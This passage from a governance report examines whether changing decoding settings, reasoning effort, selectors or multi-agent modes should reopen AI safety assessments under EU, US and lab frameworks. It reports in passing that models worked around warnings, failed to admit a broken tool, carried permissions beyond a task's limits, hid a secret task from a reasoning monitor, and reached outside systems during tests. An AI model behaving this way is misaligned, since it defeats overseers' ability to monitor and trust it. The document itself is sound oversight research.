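OpenAI has no current plans to let users switch Astra's reasoning off. Without written reasoning, a monitor has only the model's actions to go on, and Astra can do far more without reasoning than its predecessors could. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems before. Withholding a setting takes less work than testing it, but OpenAI could change its plans, and GPT-5.2 did offer the option.

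### A new time budget after release

Twenty-six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. They have a new setting, a time budget that guides how long they work. OpenAI reran some of its alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year and added the results to Astra's card. The table shows how often the model behaved badly in two of these tests, as a share of runs.

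| Behaviour | Maximum reasoning effort | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Not admitting that a search tool was broken | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The time budget made little difference to the first behaviour. Failures of the second kind were up to twice as common with a time budget as at maximum reasoning effort, though still rare compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 77.8%. OpenAI warns against reading much into the results for the one-year budget, because Astra spent less simulated time on its tasks under that budget and may have been less engaged.

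Sequence length had a clearer effect. When dots did a series of related tasks, each with its own limits on what the agent was allowed to do, they sometimes carried information or permissions over from one task to another. Reviewers flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Adding an explicit reasoning budget made no real difference to the shorter series but improved results on the longer one, so the effect of a setting can depend on how long the model has been working.

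This is the closest case here to proper change control. OpenAI identified a new setting, tested several values of it, published results that were not all favorable, and dated the addition. The tests covered alignment and prompt injection. They did not repeat all of Astra's original assessment, and OpenAI describes them as a selection.

### Multi-agent and Deep Think modes

xAI offers Grok 4.20 in a single-agent mode and in a multi-agent mode, in which several subagents work on a request. Unlike OpenAI with the early Pro models, xAI published results for both modes side by side, at least for some tests.

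| Test (lower is better) | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Answers changed to suit a user's mistaken hint | 4% | 3% |
| Answers that shifted with a user's stated belief | 35% | 38% |
| Error in the model's stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Dishonest answers under pressure | 27% | Not reported |
| Harmful agentic tasks carried out | 30% | Not reported |
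| Successful prompt injections | 33% | Not reported |

On the tests xAI ran in both modes, the results differ little except in calibration, which was worse in the multi-agent mode. Subagents that agree with each other may raise the system's confidence more than its accuracy. The missing results in the last column matter more, because they include the two misuse tests on which the single-agent mode performed worst and cover tasks in which a team of agents could plausibly act differently from a single agent.

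xAI explains one of the gaps. The honesty test replaces the system prompt, which would interfere with the subagents' instructions. This is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to apply old tests to a new setting, because a test written for one model in one conversation may not run at all on a system of several. The company gives no such reason for leaving out the misuse tests. It also ran its tests of dangerous capabilities in single-agent mode, although several agents working together might well score higher. An outsider cannot estimate u for Grok's multi-agent mode, because xAI has published no capability result for it in those areas.

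Google has a comparable mode, Deep Think, for especially hard problems. The Gemini 3 Deep Think evaluation document described earlier gives benchmark results over eight attempts. These measure capability, so they cannot replace tests of how the mode handles harmful requests.

### Claude Code's default effort

The cases above concern settings that a company chose at launch or introduced with a new product. In March 2026, Anthropic changed a default on models that people were already using. It published its own account that April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

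When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding agent, in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users complained that the model thought so long that the program seemed frozen, and that the long thinking used up their allowance. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but was much faster. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the program.

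Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, adding a notice at startup and a selector beside the text box, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, it restored high effort as the default. Opus 4.7, released later that month, defaults to an even higher level. Anthropic now calls the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

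Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that subscribers to the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, and of the Claude desktop app could not change the default setting. It also reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, planned to test high effort as the default for business customers. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's later statement that it had reversed the change a week before the article. Cherny's remarks may have been older than the article, or the products may have changed at different times.

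Anthropic found it hard to work out what had gone wrong, because two other changes overlapped with this one.

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A system prompt that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

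Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the complaints. The change that shortened replies had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations during the investigation revealed a 3% drop in quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the failure to catch all three problems to internal builds that differed from the public one, narrow tests and a bug that appeared only in old sessions. That explanation fits the second and third changes better than the first, because Anthropic had measured the loss from lower effort beforehand but misjudged how much users would mind.

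The best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the model's reasoning had become shallower and that it had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. This could affect safety as well as quality, because an agent that edits code before reading it is more likely to damage something. However, her data cannot show that the effort setting caused the shift unless they separate the periods in the table. The cleanest comparison would be between sessions just before 4 March and sessions from then until 26 March, when the bug appeared.

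Anthropic discusses intelligence, speed and usage limits but not refusals or other safety behaviour, though it may have tested these without reporting it. We can't reliably predict how the change affected safety from the earlier experiments on smaller models, because less reasoning made some models safer and others less safe.

The remedies have the same emphasis. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it also promised a waiting period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout. These measures are sound and would probably have caught the shorter-replies problem. But the second promise covers only changes that might reduce intelligence, so it would not obviously apply to a new setting that made the model both more capable and more willing to help with an attack.

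The change was also harder for some customers to notice. A programmer who works with Claude Code interactively sees poor answers and can correct them. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, a drop in quality stays hidden until a few tasks later. A drop in caution would presumably stay hidden in the same way.

### APIs without sampling controls

Some providers have stopped letting customers change temperature and truncation settings. These settings are locked, for example, on recent Claude models and on Moonshot AI's own API for Kimi K2.6, as described earlier.

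Fixing the temperature simplifies a safety sign-off. In the burglary example, a model that complied 2% of the time at a temperature of 1 complied 4.8% of the time at 1.3, so a developer that lets customers choose any temperature has to test a range of them. If every request runs at 1, thorough testing at that setting covers them all, and no customer can run the model at an untested temperature where its behavior suddenly changes.

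Fixing the temperature simplifies change control less than it seems to, because customers can usually still change reasoning effort, which shifted measured safety far more than temperature did in the published experiments. They can also send the same request repeatedly. A customer who sends the burglary request eight times at the fixed temperature has a 14.9% chance of getting at least one compliant reply, about three times the chance from a single request at temperature 1.3.

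A provider can also change sampling values that customers cannot set. Such a change can reach everyone at once and can be deliberate or accidental, as when a fault affected Anthropic's top-k sampling in 2025. Unlike customers who set a temperature of 0.7 in each request, customers who cannot set one have no record of a requested value, so they would have to infer a change from the model's answers, as Claude Code's users did.

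Fixing the temperature also stops outside researchers from running temperature sweeps, so only the provider's staff and testers with its permission can check that the fixed value is a safe choice. Publishing the value and a short table of refusal results at temperatures above and below it would restore most of what researchers lost, without letting customers change the setting again.

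## What laws, codes and lab frameworks say should reopen an assessment

Anthropic chose what to measure before it lowered Claude Code's default effort, and OpenAI chose how many tests to repeat for each Pro model. Outside rules now affect such decisions. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union began enforcing its rules on advanced models that August, and laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. These rules contain little about decoding settings, so whether changing a setting reopens an assessment usually depends on words such as "materially" and "substantially".

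Take an invented model that its provider signed off at a default temperature of 0.7 and medium reasoning effort, with one answer per request. The provider now considers three changes:

- raising the default temperature to 1.0
- adding a selector that returns the best of eight answers
- raising the default effort to high, a level that customers could already choose.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed text is the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones, and concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and mass manipulation. A change that leads a chatbot to help slightly more burglars probably falls outside the chapter, unless it also weakens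 the chatbot's protection against harms on that scale.

A company that signs the Code writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Measure 7.2 requires the report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and to give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". If the justification rests on refusals measured at temperatures between 0.5 and 0.8, the company could list any default temperature outside that range as such a condition, though the Measure does not require anything so specific.

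Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". It gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so. More training, new tools and an "increase in inference compute" are given as possible causes.
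3. The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer requests. The selector would multiply it by about eight, and higher effort would raise it by an amount that depends on how much longer the model reasons. The Code treats extra compute as one way a model might change materially, so neither increase is a trigger unless the resulting change is material. The glossary does not define "material".

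The chapter's categories are broad enough to include temperature, truncation and selectors, though it does not mention them. Propensities are a model's tendencies, including unreliability and using its abilities harmfully. Affordances include access to other AI models, computing power and the ability to run in parallel, which together come close to describing a selector. The appendix also lists "model configurations" as affordances, and these arguably include a default temperature.

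When the provider makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it has to finish the new report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. The full assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add protections and start again. The provider can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate. For a temperature change, it could probably keep its risk scenarios and mainly rerun the refusal tests.

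Even so, Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and they generally expect independent outside evaluators to take part. A provider that can change a temperature setting in a minute therefore has a strong incentive to decide that the change is immaterial.

Under Measure 1.2, signatories commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define in advance. The measure's examples include points defined by inference compute or affordances. If the results are worrying, the provider moves on to a broader assessment. This approach suits the effort and selector changes well, and a provider can add temperature to its list of trigger points.

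### What might count as material

For dangerous capabilities, the Code's rule on safety margins gives the word some content. Measure 4.1 requires providers to set measurable risk tiers and to leave room for later improvements and for tests that failed to draw out everything a model could do. In the notation used earlier for Pro models, s is the tested score, u the gain from the new setting and t the score that would change the decision. If m is the safety margin, the justification survives as long as

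s + u + m < t

Suppose the model scored 62 on a virology test, the next tier begins at 80, and the provider promised to stay at least 10 points below it. A selector that adds 5 points brings the score to 67, which keeps the promised margin. One that adds 12 brings it to 74, only 6 points below the tier, and that gain would be hard to call immaterial. The provider has to test the selector to learn how many points it adds, so it can hardly dismiss the change without testing.

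The temperature change is harder to judge. In most published experiments, average unsafe-response rates varied little at temperatures below 1.0, which supports treating the change as immaterial. That argument is weaker if the provider has never tested this model at 1.0, or if its justification relies on near-perfect refusal of a few very dangerous requests.

A provider that raises the default effort level can point out that customers could already use the higher one. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, including by adjusting test-time compute, so the first assessment should already have covered the model's abilities at high effort. But the change alters what most users receive, and under the Code, widely used versions are among those that make up a model's risk. A regulator could reasonably treat the change as a material change in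 use.

A lower default, like Anthropic's in March, fits the Code's text less well. The Code lists an increase in compute as an example but not a decrease, so a provider would have to notice for itself that the model's propensities had changed.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A provider can avoid some of the Code's duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model normally has to have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. Models that were on the market before the Code's publication also qualify. In either case, the provider must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

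1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. It has no known difference, for example in propensities or safety mitigations, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

For such comparisons, "model" in the glossary means a single version. The glossary gives examples of versions that differ in fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. It doesn't mention decoding settings, but the list is not exhaustive, so a provider could probably compare the changed configuration with the signed-off one.

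The selector would tend to fail the second condition because its purpose is to raise scores, and higher effort would tend to fail for the same reason. A higher temperature would usually pass, but in that case the condition is a poor guide to safety. Raising the temperature to 1.3 might well lower benchmark scores, yet in the OLMo experiment described earlier it more than doubled unsafe responses under one judge. The third condition should catch this, but it covers only known differences, and a provider that has not tested refusals at the new temperature does not know of any.

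A provider that succeeds does not need to obtain an outside evaluation, publish a summary of its report or make the update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the most capable models. It must still reassess a model whose justification has failed.

### The Act, the Code and enforcement

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate those risks. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though the Code itself says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. A company that has not signed must meet the same obligations by other means, so it could not ignore a risky selector just because Measure 7.6 did not bind it.

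The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

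The Office does not approve changes in advance. The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends in the updated report, normally within five business days of completing it. Checking those decisions will be difficult. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that would attract far more notice than a new default temperature.

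These duties mostly don't apply to third-party hosts. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, and changing the temperature involves no training.

The Act separately requires a new conformity assessment (a check against its requirements) for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changing a hiring tool's temperature could qualify if it made the tool's decisions less consistent. However, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed certain high-risk rules until December 2027,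 and those for systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in that report.

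SB 53 does not mention decoding settings or inference compute, and it does not define "substantially modified". The term may not cover settings, because when the law counts the computation behind a model, it includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", which all suggest changes to the weights. However, a selector that made a model much better at designing weapons would defeat the purpose of the old risk summary, and the word "version" is loose enough to include a model with that selector.

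The legislature largely left companies to decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it makes that decision. A company could meet this requirement by stating that any new selector counts as such a change. OpenAI's published framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, gives no test for substantial modification.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. The state then agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, so reassessment will probably depend, as it does there, on whether a model is substantially modified. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two but adds independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, the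 first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An auditor with access to internal records could ask why a company changed a default without new tests, which readers of a public report usually can't do. A specific rule on decoding settings in New York or Illinois would depart from California's approach.

### OpenAI's frameworks

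OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Examples of such changes are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant features. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation, but the company's leadership again decides.

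Inference-time changes can count under this rule if they make either report inapplicable. The best-of-eight selector could make the capabilities report inapplicable by pushing the model past a danger threshold. Higher default effort probably would not, because OpenAI already aims to test capability at the highest settings. A temperature that weakened refusals might make the safeguards report inapplicable even if capabilities stayed the same, but someone would have to measure the effect first.

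The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits OpenAI to updating a Model Report when the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined", the same test the Code uses. OpenAI lists further training, riskier integration into its own systems and serious incidents as examples but, unlike the Code, leaves out increases in inference compute. The list is illustrative, so a large increase could still qualify, but an employee who relied on it might not consider whether a selector calls for an update.

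OpenAI's wording on lighter tests is also weaker than the Code's. The Code says signatories "will continuously" assess risk, including by running such tests at suitable trigger points. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk profile has materially changed. The document is a public summary, so the company may have stricter internal rules.

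Later changes mainly concern training and internal use. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The safeguards it described in November include a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These checks may catch a dangerous model earlier, but they would not obviously catch a new default setting on a released model, because that model has already passed the last review.

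### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capability had accumulated. Improvements in prompting, tools or selection could count towards the second trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes version 3.0, released on 24 February, as a substantial revision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle.

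Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the new structure centred on Risk Reports. When Anthropic introduced these reports, it planned to publish one every three to six months and to add a discussion of any significantly more capable model released in between. A changed selector might count as such a model if it made a large enough difference. A changed temperature would probably not be discussed until the next report, if at all.

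Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers. These powers make the reports harder to dismiss as self-assessment, but they do not require a new assessment when something changes between reports.

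The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a further risk assessment of a released model when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. A corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough for release. A selector that raised scores could trigger a further assessment even if the weights had not changed. A temperature setting that made refusals less reliable would be less likely to trigger one, because performance would be the same or worse.

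The table applies each instrument to the three changes. It assumes that the provider tested high effort for dangerous capabilities before release, but never tested a temperature of 1.0 or a selector.

| Instrument | Trigger | Temperature 0.7 to 1.0 | Best-of-eight selector | Default effort medium to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Justification "materially undermined" | Open; yes if the report lists it as a condition | Probably yes, unless tests show a small gain | Open; depends on whether use has changed materially |
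| EU Code, Measure 1.2 | Trigger points that the provider sets, for lighter tests | Only if the provider included it | Likely | Likely |
| California, SB 53 | "Substantially modified version" | Probably no | Arguable; depends on the developer's own test | Probably no |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Probably close to California's | Probably no | Arguable | Probably no |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Significant deployment change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Only if it weakens safeguards | Yes, if it could reach a new threshold | Probably no |
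| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Basis for accepting risk "materially undermined" | Open, but easy to overlook | Possible, although compute is not among the examples | Probably no |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Regular reports, or a significantly more capable model | Probably no | Only if the gain is large | Probably no |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Probably no | Possible | Probably no |

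## Deciding which changes need re-evaluation

Under most of these rules, the provider decides whether a change is material and how much to retest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has written a sample policy for developers called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. Under it, a company would carry out a "partial or complete reassessment" when, among other things, a change to the inference environment could affect safety. That wording plausibly covers decoding settings, but it includes no method for choosing between a partial and a complete reassessment.

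The procedure below offers one. It is a synthesis of the evidence and rules described so far, not an established standard.

### Five questions and four responses

The provider works through these questions in order:

1. Does the provider intend the change to leave the probability of every output as it was, as with a move to faster hardware? If so, engineers run an equivalence check. If the change passes, they log it and stop. If it fails, they continue down the list.
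2. Does every configuration that could now occur lie inside the evaluated range? If so, a log entry is enough.
3. Does the change alter single answers, as a new temperature or truncation rule does? It then needs at least a targeted safety regression test.
4. Does it add samples, selection or reasoning that could raise the model's capability? It then needs a full reassessment, unless the capability tests at sign-off already drew out at least as much ability. In that case, a targeted test of refusals and other safety behaviour is enough.
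5. Does it give users control of a setting? The provider then answers the earlier questions for every value that users could choose.

If the last three answers call for different responses, the provider follows the most demanding one.

| Response | What the provider does | Who may approve the change |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Records the old and new values, the reason and the date | An engineer other than the requester |
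| Equivalence check | Confirms that outputs match the old configuration's within a set tolerance | The head of the serving team |
| Targeted safety regression test | Reruns the safety tests that the change could plausibly affect | The safety team |
| Full capability and safety reassessment | Repeats the dangerous-capability and safety tests on the new configuration and reviews the safeguards | Whoever made the original sign-off decision |

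The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because a provider can overestimate its evaluated range. If it tested temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 at medium effort, and every effort level at a temperature of 0.7, it still hasn't tested a temperature of 1.0 at high effort. Tests at the two ends of a range can also miss a peak in unsafe answers between them. With Claude as the judge, Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers from OLMo at a temperature of 1.3 than at either 1.0 or 1.6. The range also applies only to the weights, prompts and safeguards used in the tests, so a new system prompt can put a service outside the range even if every decoding setting stays the same.

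### Six changes

Suppose a provider signed off a chatbot at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95, medium effort and one answer per request, and didn't let users change these settings. It tested refusals only at these settings, but it tested dangerous capabilities at high effort too.

| Change | Response | What would alter the response |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.7 | Targeted test | Log only, if the refusal tests had covered 0.7 |
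| Top-p of 0.95 removed | Targeted test | Log only, if they had covered sampling without truncation |
| One answer replaced by the best of eight, chosen by a helpfulness reward model | Full reassessment | Targeted test, if the capability tests had allowed for eight attempts and a good selector |
| Default effort raised from medium to high | Targeted test | Full reassessment, if the capability tests had stopped at medium |
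| Default effort lowered from medium to low | Targeted test | Log only, if the refusal and agent tests had covered low effort |
| Temperature opened to API users, from 0 to 2 | Targeted test across the whole range | A smaller test, if the provider set a lower maximum |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 is probably the least risky of the six changes. Larsen's average stability index fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0, so lowering the temperature part of the way from 1.0 will rarely make a large difference. The change still deserves a small test, because a lower temperature makes the model's most likely behavior even more likely. If the sign-off testers drew many answers per prompt, the prompts to rerun are those that the model answered unsafely in roughly half or more of the draws. A lower temperature also doesn't necessarily make results more consistent. *ReasonBENCH* (2025)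 found that, in repeated runs of GPT-4.1 Nano, the quality of reasoning varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

Removing top-p needs re-evaluation, even though the average effects of truncation in published experiments were mostly small. Chen and colleagues saw safety worsen at extremely high values of top-p, and removing the rule is equivalent to setting top-p to 1, its maximum. The change also affects every token. If the rule had excluded 1% of the probability at each step on average, a 500-token reply would now contain about five tokens that the signed-off service could not have produced at those points. Most would be harmless, but on the plain burglary request the change raises compliance from zero to 2%. A test that samples one reply per prompt would miss that failure 98% of the time, so this test needs fewer prompts and more replies to each.

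The best-of-eight selector calls for the most extensive re-evaluation because it can raise capability and weaken refusals at the same time. It is also easy to add, since best-of-N needs no extra training and works with almost any model, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain because several would cost too much. A provider is therefore likely to reuse its existing helpfulness model.

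A safety filter in front of the selector does not necessarily remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) tested this setup on 228,608 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 256 for each prompt. The software discarded every answer that the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged and returned the highest-scoring one left. A second classifier then checked whether that answer was safe. As N grew, the filter less often left only unsafe answers, but when it left both safe and unsafe ones, an unsafe answer more often scored highest. The reward model's scores rose with N, while those from a judge that penalised unsafe and unresponsive answers fell.

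Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the training data. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns which is better but not whether either is acceptable, so it may select the least bad of eight bad answers. They added a "none of these" option to the training data and drew answers in small batches, stopping when one was good enough. When tuned for caution, the method cut such failures by 70% in their experiments. A provider that used this method would have a better selector but would still need to test it, because the selector would be new to the signed-off configuration.

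The existing capability results still apply at the higher default effort, so the provider mainly needs to learn how longer reasoning affects the model's refusals. Reasoning made Qwen3 less safe and appeared to make Grok safer, and neither result predicts how another model will behave. The targeted test should include long agent tasks, since a model that works longer has more chances to get around a restriction. It should also check that replies still fit under the output cap.

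Providers should run the test even when they lower reasoning effort, because a weaker model isn't necessarily safer. Shorter reasoning did little to protect Chen and colleagues' models against jailbreaks, and an agent that reasons less may act before it has read enough. If the provider monitors its agents' reasoning, the test should also measure how well the monitor works at the new level. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra was more successful at hiding a secret task from a monitor that read only its reasoning.

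If API users can set the temperature, each value they can choose is a new configuration. Without truncation, compliance with the plain burglary request rises from 2% at a temperature of 1 to 12.5% at 2. Compliance with the disguised request is highest at the low end, where the model complies every time under greedy decoding. An attacker can try both ends of the range, so the provider should record each prompt's worst result across the range as well as the average at each temperature. A maximum of 1.0 would exclude the region where OLMo's failures rose sharply and still leave customers most of the useful range.

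The provider could also protect refusals directly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compares three ways to do this. Its own method returns a refusal whenever greedy decoding would have refused. Safety classifiers are simple to run but make decisions separately from the model. SafeDecoding shifts the first few tokens of a reply towards the choices of a safety-tuned version of the model. The chosen method would become part of the signed-off configuration, and the provider would have to test it at the temperatures it offers.

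### Changes that combine or accumulate

Changes that look harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Suppose one engineer tests the best-of-eight selector on the plain burglary request while top-p is still 0.95. The model never complies, because truncation removes the compliant token from all eight draws. Another engineer removes top-p, tests with single answers and finds 2% compliance, which the team accepts. If both changes ship and the selector favours compliance, users get a configuration that neither engineer tested, with a compliance rate of 14.9%.

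Combined changes don't always interact this way. When Prasad and Pal combined temperature with quantization, the joint effect was mostly no larger than the sum of the separate effects. But a provider can find out only by testing the combination, so it should apply the five questions to the complete configuration it is about to ship, including changes it has approved but not yet released.

Small steps cause a different problem. Suppose a provider raises the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 in six steps of 0.1, and accepts each step if compliance with the plain burglary request, without truncation, rises by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

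| Temperature | Compliance | Rise since the previous step | Rise since sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (signed off) | 0.4% | – | – |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 1.1 | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 1.2 | 3.8% | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 1.3 | 4.8% | 1.0 points | 4.4 points |

Every step passes if the provider compares it with the previous one, even though compliance ends up about twelve times as high as at the start. The move to 1.0 fails if the provider compares it with the signed-off configuration instead. That configuration should therefore remain the baseline until a new full assessment replaces it.

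Such drift can happen without any intent to avoid scrutiny. *Sampling Drift*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes an illustrative product whose team lowers the temperature to make a demonstration livelier, lowers top-p after a complaint about repetitive answers, and adds a frequency penalty after an incident. The team then replaces the model and keeps all three values. (Lowering top-p was a mistake from the start, since it reduces variety.) No test reveals the drift, because every test runs under the current settings. The post recommends a written reason beside each non-default value, an automatic check that blocks undocumented changes, and an audit every quarter and whenever the model changes. These are one engineer's suggestions, but they take little effort, and the written reasons would help a safety team judge whether a setting still has a purpose.

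Incident reports are a poor substitute for such audits. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, points out that the US database of harmful events involving medical devices cannot capture gradual decline, which is not a reportable event. A slow rise in a chatbot's unsafe-response rate could likewise go unnoticed if no single reply prompts an investigation.

### Approving a range in advance

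A provider that expects to adjust a setting repeatedly can ask for approval of the whole range before it starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an established process of this kind for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a law now exempts changes consistent with an authorised predetermined change control plan, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

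*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025, and the current version also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). A plan has three parts, which would apply to a chatbot's temperature roughly as follows.

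| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer provides | Possible equivalent for temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Each planned change, with its limits | The default may move between 0.5 and 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 and one answer per request |
| Modification Protocol | Test methods, pass criteria fixed beforehand, and procedures for updating the device and informing users | A named set of refusal tests, a fixed judge, a maximum rise in the unsafe-response rate since sign-off, and a gradual rollout |
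| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination | Livelier replies against weaker refusals, checked at every effort level on offer |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol and documents the result. If a change fails the pass criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing with the original would catch the six small temperature steps above, and comparing with the previous version would help show which step did the most harm.

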